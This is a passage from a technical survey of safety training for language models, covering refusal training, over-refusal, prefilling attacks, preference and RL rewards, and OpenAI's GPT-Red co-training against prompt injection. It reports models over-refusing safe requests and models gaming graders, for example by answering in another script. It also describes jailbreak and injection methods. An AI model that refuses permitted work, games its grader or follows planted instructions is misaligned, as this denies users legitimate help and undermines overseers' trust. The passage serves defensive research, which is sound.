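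The matched examples prevented most of the damage on maths and database tasks, where words such as "inject" and "drop" can sound dangerous but have ordinary technical meanings. They did not restore the original refusal rates, and the model still refused more than half of the hardest harmless requests. Attacks also succeeded somewhat more often than with Alpaca.

This comparison changed both the number and the kind of benign examples. A further test varied how closely the benign examples matched the triggers. With looser rewrites as training data, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%, while attack success on SorryBench fell from 8.0% to around 4%. Close counterparts therefore seem to matter, though they make it harder for the model to learn the refusals.

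The exact figures deserve some caution. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) avoids this method because it undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, and the size of the undercount depends on the model's style. A 95.8% refusal rate on school maths is also extreme. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) also trained a Llama model on refusals and Alpaca examples, but it still solved about 57% of the problems in the same maths benchmark when the prompt included worked examples. Matched examples may help less when the refusal training does less damage.

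### The first few tokens

A model can learn to refuse based on a poor cue, and refusal training can also affect only a small part of the response. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful response very unlikely just by making its first token unlikely. Once that token is in place, the rest of the response may be as likely as it was before training.

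In 2024 this looked like a general weakness of safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained models and their base models on harmful responses, and found that they differed most over the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

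The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, responded harmfully to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to supply the beginning. When a reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prefilling attacks.

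More recent work explains why training concentrates on the opening. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the derivative of −log p with respect to that token's score is p − 1. Suppose that after a harmful request, the base model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.02. The derivative is −0.98, so training raises that token's score sharply. After "I'm sorry, but I", the model may already give "can't" a probability of 0.95, so the derivative is −0.05 and training has much less effect. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a general version of this result for both SFT and direct preference optimisation, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to token-by-token training.

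Different demonstrations can still extend the effect further into a reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary examples and 256 "safety recovery examples", in which some replies begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The success rate of five-token prefilling attacks fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of forty-token attacks from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Attacks that add an optimised string to the request still succeeded 18.4% of the time on one benchmark, about half as often as before.

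A deeper refusal can still depend on the wrong cue. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama-2 with a version of this method and Alpaca data, the share of general requests it refused rose from 7.8% to 33.3%. With trigger-matched examples instead, the share rose only to 12.2%.

Other training designs affect different parts of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes ordinary safety training as shallow. It has the model write an assessment and a decision before answering, and the changes from training spread across the assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses preference training in stages and reports that this suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method.

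A model may also keep detecting harm after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through responses, and examined the model's internal state there. The longer the response, the easier it was to tell from that state whether the response was harmful. Shallow refusals are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information about harm later in the response.

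### Refusal inside the network

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, so subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in that space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing this direction from the activations of several chat models largely disabled their refusals, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

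The internal structure is more complicated. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that their directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adjusting the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The dial still describes the behaviour fairly well, even though the categories share only part of their internal mechanism.

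Refusal is also partly separate from detecting harm. *Minionese* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal have different directions, and that the harmfulness signal can persist when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. If so, some red-team findings call for a stronger link between the harm signal the model already has and its decision to refuse. Training that only makes the model refuse more often would mostly lower the refusal criterion c, while a better link to harm should raise the discriminability d'.

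The training method affects what the model learns. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with ordinary SFT, with SFT on responses that reason about safety before deciding, and with ORPO, a form of preference training. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, then the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
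|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

In all three models, ordinary SFT did worst on both measures, and the refusal directions it produced resembled those from ORPO more than those from reasoning data. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the components with the greatest effect on refusal. In Llama after SFT, the main one was a single attention head, which moves information between tokens, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a late MLP block, which transforms each token's activations separately, and it promoted refusal. Qwen relied mostly on MLP blocks whatever the training method, so which components affect refusal also depends on the original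 model.

These differences may help explain which attacks work. After SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and other attacks that reframe a request, while Qwen was more vulnerable to encoded requests. Three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters are too few to establish the connection, and the comparison with ORPO is inexact because it used a different number of prompts. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that finding localised refusal components does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

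### How far refusals carry over

Rephrasing a harmful question as an instruction can weaken a model's refusal. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took questions from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset and used GPT-3.5 to write safe responses, most of them refusals. They trained some models on the questions and others on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions.

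Larger changes in style can matter more. In the experiment from *AutoRed* mentioned earlier, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of the system's prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o, plus 7,000 general examples. They then measured attack success on four sets of prompts:

| Test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed Hard (same style as the training prompts) | 70.37% | 0.37% |
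| ReNeLLM (another automated attack) | 44.55% | 19.35% |
| CodeChameleon (another automated attack) | 2.56% | 3.66% |
| BeaverTails (prompts written by people) | 1.57% | 0.14% |

The refusals clearly carried over to ReNeLLM, where attack success fell by more than half. But a developer who had tested only on AutoRed's own prompts would have thought the problem was almost solved. CodeChameleon and BeaverTails provide little evidence of whether the refusals transfer, because the model already refused nearly all of those prompts. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, dropped slightly from 7.2 to 7.0.

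Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap. Ordinary SFT nearly halved the success rate of attacks on Llama in StrongREJECT, but on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, another set of adversarial requests, it only reduced the rate from 55.5% to 47.8%.

These experiments all tested chat replies, and none measured how well refusals learned in one language carry over to another. Microsoft's red team got Phi-3.5-MoE to produce harmful content in all four languages it tried, which shows that a failure can occur across languages but not how well a fix would carry over. A refusal that depends on particular English words would probably carry over badly, while one that depends on the meaning of the request has a better chance. Qwen's trouble with encoded requests suggests that refusals can depend too much on wording, since encoding changes a request's form but not its meaning.

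Tool use raises a different problem from chat. An agent's first output may be a command to open a file or search a mailbox, where an apology has no obvious place. The harmful detail may appear only several steps later, as in the paired records from *StepSafe*. If the office assistant could send emails, its makers would need demonstrations in which it stops before sending a harmful message and others in which it sends a legitimate one. They would also need to test those cases directly, because their chat results would be a poor substitute.

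Later training can also weaken refusals, even when the new task is harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same task barely affected a Gemma model. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found that refusals lasted better when the original safety data was unlike the later training data, with harmfulness scores up to 10.33% lower. An operator who fine-tunes a repaired model on its own documents therefore needs to repeat the safety tests.

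### How many demonstrations are enough?

In an early study, Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained three small models. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Standard capability scores hardly changed. But with 2,000 examples, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

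It would be easy to conclude that over-refusal sets in somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, but newer measurements don't support a fixed threshold:

| Experiment | Safety examples | Ordinary examples | Model | Safe XSTest prompts refused or hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,000 | 20,000 | LLaMA 7B | More than 50% |
| Kim and Kim | 256 | 1,024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% |
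| Nguyen and colleagues | 4,000 | 16,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 4,000 | 16,000 | Gemma-2-9B | 36.0% |

Kim and Kim's model was trained on only 256 safety examples, yet it refused about as many safe prompts as the same base model trained on 4,000. Safety examples made up a fifth of the data in both cases. The similar results could be a coincidence, since the experiments used different safety data and judged refusals differently, but they suggest that the share of safety examples may matter more than their number. Gemma refused safe prompts at a lower rate after identical training, so the rate also depends heavily on the model.

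Preference training has produced similarly uneven results. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), most models kept fairly stable refusal rates on harmless requests as the number of safety samples grew. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose rate rose sharply after 2,000 samples and exceeded 20% near 4,000, although it was also the safest model in the comparison.

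### Changing what the model learns

Kim and Kim's main experiment suggests that SFT can teach more than the crude refusals seen in these results. They kept the requests the same and trained base models on different versions of the responses. In the original data, most responses opened with a stock refusal sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explained the problem. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of safe requests that look harmful. Its last two columns apply the signal-detection formulas to those averages, counting every response that did not comply as a refusal.

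| Responses in the 256 safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests answered | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and explanation | 2% | 40% | 1.80 | −1.15 |
| One of 15 varied sentences and explanation | 2% | 55% | 2.18 | −0.96 |
| Explanation only | 4% | 65% | 2.14 | −0.68 |
| Explanation that names the request | 4.5% | 75% | 2.37 | −0.51 |

Removing the stock sentence let the model answer many more safe requests, at the price of a few more harmful ones. On four tests with jailbreak-style prompts, safety was about the same with and without it. By d', varying the sentence worked about as well as dropping it, and most of the remaining difference between the two lies in how readily the model refuses. (The model answered so few harmful requests that small errors in those rates would shift d' noticeably.)

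Repeating the same opening seems to matter as much as the refusal itself. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the share of safe requests that the model answered fell from 65% to 45%, though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. A fixed opening sets the safety examples apart as a group, and the model can learn to produce it from superficial cues.

The researchers also tried to create such a cue deliberately by adding the stock sentence only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% for the model trained on explanations alone. The other chosen words also led to more refusals of harmless requests that contained them. The effect was not entirely limited to requests containing the chosen word, since the model also refused more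 harmless requests about money whichever word the researchers chose.

For the office assistant, 300 copies of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" would therefore be a poor set of responses. Each response could instead say that the requested email would trick staff into giving away their passwords, and offer an honest notice about phishing. The wording should vary between responses.

Harmless counterparts to harmful requests remain useful even when the training responses contain detailed reasoning. *STAR-1* (2025) trained reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples and found signs of over-refusal. It then rewrote the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure and added 915 of these, with answers, to the training data. Over-refusal fell and average reasoning scores rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%, but the average safety rate dropped from 94.0% to 90.3%.

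## Preference training and reinforcement learning on discovered failures

SFT uses only part of a finding because its loss has no term for the logged bad response. Preference training can also learn from bad responses, either from ranked pairs or through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes new responses during training and a grader scores them.

### From a logged failure to a preference pair

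A preference pair is one request with two responses, one of them marked as better. For the office assistant, the pair uses the original request for a fake password-reset email. The rejected response is the email from the log. The chosen response explains the refusal and offers an honest notice instead.

The benign counterparts also need preference pairs. When a user asks for the honest notice, the notice is the chosen response and a refusal is the rejected one. If developers leave these pairs out, refusal is the chosen response in every comparison in the safety data.

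A log rarely contains enough bad responses to cover all related requests. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) got more by fine-tuning a copy of the model to answer harmful requests and collecting its responses. They took the safe responses from models that already had safety training.

Microsoft trained Phi-3 on such pairs after SFT, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For one pair, the DPO loss is

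L = −log σ(m)

m = β [log (P_θ(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (P_θ(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x))]

Here x is the system message and request, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. P_θ is the probability under the model in training, and P_ref is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken after SFT. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. β is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference between the two logarithms. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin m into a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as m grows, so the loss is close to zero when m is large.

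Suppose β is 0.5 and the office assistant initially assigns a log-probability of −42 to the chosen response and −30 to the phishing email. The table shows the start of training and two possible results.

| | log P(chosen) | log P(rejected) | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome 1 | −40 | −36 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Outcome 2 | −44 | −40 | 4 | 0.02 |

In outcome 1, the chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 6, so m = 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4. In outcome 2, both responses have become less likely, but the phishing email has lost 10 and the chosen response only 2, so the margin and the DPO loss are the same. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the chosen response less likely.

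The strength of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(m), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 in either outcome, so training on this pair almost stops. Yet the phishing email is still about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as the chosen response, down from about 160,000 times. This is because the loss measures change from the reference model, which strongly favoured the email.

Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism using the general form of the gradient, which shows that DPO stops reinforcing the refusal once its probability has risen somewhat more than the harmful response's. They tested the consequences by training Llama-3-8B in several ways on examples that included replies with a harmful beginning. Their method combines SFT on the safe response with a separate term that makes the harmful response less likely, and neither part depends on the margin between the two responses.

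| Llama-3-8B | Prefilling attacks | Optimised strings (GCG) | Multi-turn attacks | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Combined loss | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |

The first three columns give attack success rates. DPO did clearly worse than SFT against prefilling and about as well against optimised strings. The combined loss did better than either, which suggests that training a model on what not to say helps if it also continues to train on what to say. None of the three gave much protection against attacks spread over several turns, which the training data did not contain.

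The last column, which Zhao and colleagues present as over-refusal, may instead show the refusal rate on all of XSTest, including the unsafe prompts. Microsoft's figures for Llama-3 imply a rate of about 38% on the whole test and only 2.4% on the safe prompts. The column's starting value of 40.9% looks much more like the whole-test rate.

### Learning from the model's new responses

Logged pairs also go out of date as the model changes. After some training, the office assistant may stop writing the logged email but still write a shorter one, or a template with the link left blank, and no pair covers either. RL avoids this by taking only the request from the finding. The current model answers the request several times, the grader scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

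In a common version called GRPO, each score counts relative to the others for the same request. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use it at Microsoft to train both attacking and defending models. For response g in a group, the advantage is

A_g = (r_g − μ) / sd

where r_g is the response's score, and μ and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model.

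Suppose the office assistant gives four answers to the phishing request, and the grader scores the full email at 0, the template with a blank link at 0.2, a flat refusal at 0.6 and the refusal with an honest notice at 1. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.38, so the advantages are about −1.2, −0.7, 0.4 and 1.4. The template has a higher score than the full email, so training lowers its probability less strongly.

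If all four answers got the same score, the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that request. With a yes-or-no score, this happens when the model complies every time or refuses every time. A graded score helps because it can separate worse failures from milder ones, even when every answer fails. Nobody has to write the right answer in advance, but the grader must be able to recognise it.

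### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

The early graders were reward models trained on human rankings, which depended heavily on the instructions given to annotators. When OpenAI had people rank responses to requests about self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that starts from a written policy and needs very little human data.

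The first part of the policy, the content policy, sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The second part, the behaviour policy, assigns each category one of three types of response. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used when someone asks about methods of self-harm, acknowledges the person's distress and declines. The third type, compliance, is for requests close to the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text.

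Mu and colleagues turned this into a reward in four steps:

1. They broke the behaviour policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, and that it contains disallowed content.
2. A language model acting as grader estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a given response. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions on 518 responses that they had labelled by hand.
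3. Rules combined the propositions into five classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed content". Which propositions counted in a response's favour depended on the type of response that the request called for.
4. The researchers fitted a weight for each proposition and class, and added the weighted sum to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The total reward for a response c to a request p is

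R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_N φ_N(p, c)

where each φ is one of the grader's probabilities and each w is its weight. To fit the weights, a model wrote four responses of known quality to each request. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgemental tone, and one response with the disallowed content. Whenever response a ranks above response b, the loss is

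max(0, 1 + R(p, b) − R(p, a))

which reaches zero once the better response scores at least 1 more than the worse one. If the ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a judgemental one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. N is only 18 to 23, depending on the type of response, so the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. A change of policy means new propositions or new weights, where a reward model based on human rankings may need new rankings.

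Mu and colleagues trained a model roughly the size of GPT-4 with this reward. They compared it with a model trained on human safety rankings and another trained only for helpfulness. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model produced them.

| Safety training | Responses free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
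| Human rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human rankings produced the safest model but also by far the most over-refusal. Rule-based rewards made the model slightly less safe but kept nearly all of the helpfulness. The human evaluation included only 70 requests that called for a hard refusal, but the safety ranking was the same on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. On all three automatic classifiers used for those prompts, the model trained on human rankings scored safest and the one trained with rule-based rewards was a fairly close second. The models scored almost the same on four capability tests.

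The team then varied the training of a smaller model. Showing it a larger share of the safety prompts made it safer and slightly increased over-refusal, but improved the style of its refusals most. Changing the ratio of prompts it should refuse to prompts it should answer traded safety against over-refusal, much as changing the refusal criterion c would. A developer can therefore adjust this ratio deliberately, but doing so does not replace improving the reward. The model handled soft refusals poorly at first. Increasing the number of soft-refusal prompts from about a quarter of the number of "comply" prompts to roughly the same number improved the style of those refusals without harming the other measures.

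### Safe completions

In 2024, OpenAI's ideal hard refusal contained only an apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. Anything more counted against it, so the office assistant's offer of an honest notice would have been a flaw. OpenAI had changed its mind by 2025.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem with refusal training using OpenAI's o3. The model received two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering question, but refused outright when the wording was a little more suspicious. It had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent, which is a poor guide when a request is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

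Safe-completion training evaluates the response instead. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to test whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. Under this policy, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not an operational plan. It must still refuse a user who openly states a harmful aim, even if they ask for general information.

An SFT stage first teaches the model to reason about the written policy, as in deliberative alignment, and to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal that offers alternatives. The RL stage then gives each response the reward

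r = h × s

where s is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, and h is a helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something useful. With invented scores, the office assistant's four answers might fare like this:

| Response to the phishing request | s | h | r |
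|---|---|---|---|
| Full phishing email | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Template with a blank link | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with an honest notice | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The notice scores highest by a wide margin, but the template now scores higher than the flat refusal. Multiplying the scores leaves a flat refusal with almost no reward, so a mildly unsafe answer can outscore it unless the safety grader is strict about borderline cases.

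To measure the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were more helpful by over 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4, though some of that gain arises because a flat refusal gets the lowest mark on the scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. That would fit a reward under which a borderline answer can score higher than a refusal.

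The gap between the released models was larger. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

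Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is the best evidence that the method does more than score well with its own graders. Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests are refused and aims only to make the refusals more constructive.

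### GPT-Red: training against an attacker that learns

All of these methods need requests on which the model fails. Any collection of findings is limited, and a model can learn to resist the patterns in it while remaining vulnerable to different attacks, as happened on a small scale with *AutoRed*'s prompts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to avoid this problem by training a model to produce new attacks for as long as the defence keeps improving.

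The work is mainly about prompt injection, in which planted text gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of the developer or user. In a direct injection, the text is in the user's message and is meant to override the system message. In an indirect injection, the text is in something an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

GPT-Red is the attacker. OpenAI trained it together with a varied group of defender models, and each round goes roughly as follows:

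1. The software picks a defender, an ordinary task for it to do and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it, as a human tester would. It may change only what a real attacker could reach, usually one tool result or a few unprotected files.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker a reward of 0 if it has broken these limits.
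4. The software inserts the final attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on from there.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the original task.
6. RL updates both models.

The requirement to finish the task discourages needless refusals, as benign counterparts do in a set of demonstrations, because a defender that stopped work at the first odd sentence would get no reward. The smaller part of the training dealt with jailbreaks and used a rubric to score how close the defender's response came to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tried to raise that score, and the defender tried to lower it by refusing or giving a safe completion.

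In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it had to search for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Wallace and colleagues also found that a smaller defender became more robust on held-out tests when it trained against an attacker that was also learning than when it trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could try out its attacks first.

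OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the RL training of GPT-5.6. To make the test harder than the training, it measured how often each indirect attack succeeded over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model works on software with access to files and tools. GPT-5.6's robustness rose above 50% on these held-out sets and reached 89% on the best of them.

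This is a much stricter test than reusing the red team's prompts, as Microsoft did with Phi-3. The held-out domain is especially informative because neither its tasks nor its tools appeared in the robustness training. The stronger half of the attacks is less informative because it came from the same attacker as the weaker half and may differ more in strength than in kind. At the lower end of the range, close to half the attempts in at least one set still succeeded, although Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors keep any model from a perfect score.

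Other results were better. When GPT-Red attacked each model afresh in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition. The biggest change was in resistance to direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, which rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. This increase does not measure the effect of GPT-Red alone, because the attacks came from an attacker trained to specialise in them and five versions' worth of other changes separate the two models. GPT-5.5, released four months before GPT-5.6, is a closer comparison. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.6 had six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a direct-injection benchmark, though GPT-5.5 had itself trained against forerunners of GPT-Red.

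The results are encouraging but indirect for the makers of the office assistant. A user who asks for a phishing email under a pretext is attempting a content-policy jailbreak, and Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-Red has had less training on these jailbreaks and on multi-turn attacks. They also say they set out to measure over-refusal, but they publish no figure for it.

Microsoft's experiments fill some of this gap on a much smaller scale. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a defender against jailbreaks, alternating its updates with those of an attacker. The defender earned a higher reward for less harmful responses to harmful requests and for helpful responses to benign ones. The table includes AdvGame, an earlier method that trains both the attacker and the defender on preference pairs.

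| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Benign WildJailbreak requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Microsoft, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Microsoft, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

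The defender trained against the larger attacker was more robust but refused more benign requests. With the smaller attacker, the defender resisted far more attacks than before and answered just as many XSTest prompts, so co-training can evidently make a model better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, as well as more cautious. Progress on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks circulated by users, was modest. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because their attacker, like OpenAI's early ones, came to rely on a few ways of framing its requests. Two techniques meant to keep its output varied did not solve the problem.

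### Blanket refusal, gamed graders and slow releases

Training on a reward can accidentally produce a model that refuses everything. In OpenAI's 2024 work, the first model trained on human safety rankings refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad response, so across the rankings refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model, whose training set was just 1% safety data, came to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. The team repaired the rankings by adding refusals as bad responses to all the safe requests, and the 84.7% in the table above comes from the repaired version.

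Models trained with RL also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as with the reward behind OpenAI's goblins. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request were in another script, because it could otherwise have escaped the grader that way. In GPT-Red's training, some attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules, so that the checking program recorded a violation where a person might see none. A defender trained on such cases would be penalised for reasonable behaviour. OpenAI also had to reject jailbreaks that already contained the harmful material and only asked for it in another form, since the answer gave the user nothing new.

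Better graders reduce these errors but cost more to run. The smallest grader that Mu and colleagues tried judged 44% of propositions correctly, and the largest 94%. Larger graders reduced over-refusal and left safety about the same, so a team that uses a smaller grader to save money is likely to get a model that wrongly refuses more requests.

Training the attacker can take even more computation. GPT-Red's training used about as much as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which OpenAI calls an unprecedented amount for safety alone. OpenAI also searches separately for remaining failures. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 graphics processor to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. It continues the search after release, and reproduces, mitigates and retests the jailbreaks that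 people report.

Few developers have such a budget, but even a small RL run is slow to correct. Mu and colleagues often found faults in the data only after training had finished. Changing a proposition was much quicker than collecting new human rankings, but either fix required running RL again. Results also vary enough between runs that Microsoft repeated its comparisons with three random seeds. A fix in the weights reaches users only with a new version of the model. GPT-5.6 came four months after GPT-5.5, so a failure discovered just after one release could stay in the weights until the next.

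## Writing a fixed policy into the system message

A developer who can't wait for the next model release can write a policy rule into the system message. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the rule takes effect with the next conversation. But the rule applies only in conversations that include it, and the model may not always follow it.

### How a rule changes a response

This fix replaces the system message s with a longer message s′ and leaves the weights θ unchanged. Every factor of P_θ(y | s′, u) is then conditioned on the rule, even for unrelated requests, although the effect on them may be tiny.

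Suppose the office assistant refuses 60% of phishing requests and 5% of requests for honest notices. If a rule adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing both kinds of request, it multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and refusals rise to 92% and 28%. If it adds 2 for the phishing requests but only 0.2 for the honest ones, refusals rise to 92% and 6%. An equal shift mostly lowers the refusal criterion c, while a larger shift for phishing requests also raises the discriminability d'. The same rule wording can have either effect, because the model's weights determine how much it shifts each request.

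### Turning the phishing finding into a rule

A rule should start from the reason the response counts as a failure, not from the wording of the request. Because the office assistant also accepted the claim that a manager had approved the email, a ban on "phishing emails for staff exercises" would leave that excuse open. The assistant's makers might try these wordings:

| Rule | Likely to catch | Likely to refuse wrongly |
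|---|---|---|
| Vague: "Put safety first and be careful with requests about phishing." | Blatant requests, and some of those that come with an excuse | Honest notices about phishing, because the topic is all the rule mentions |
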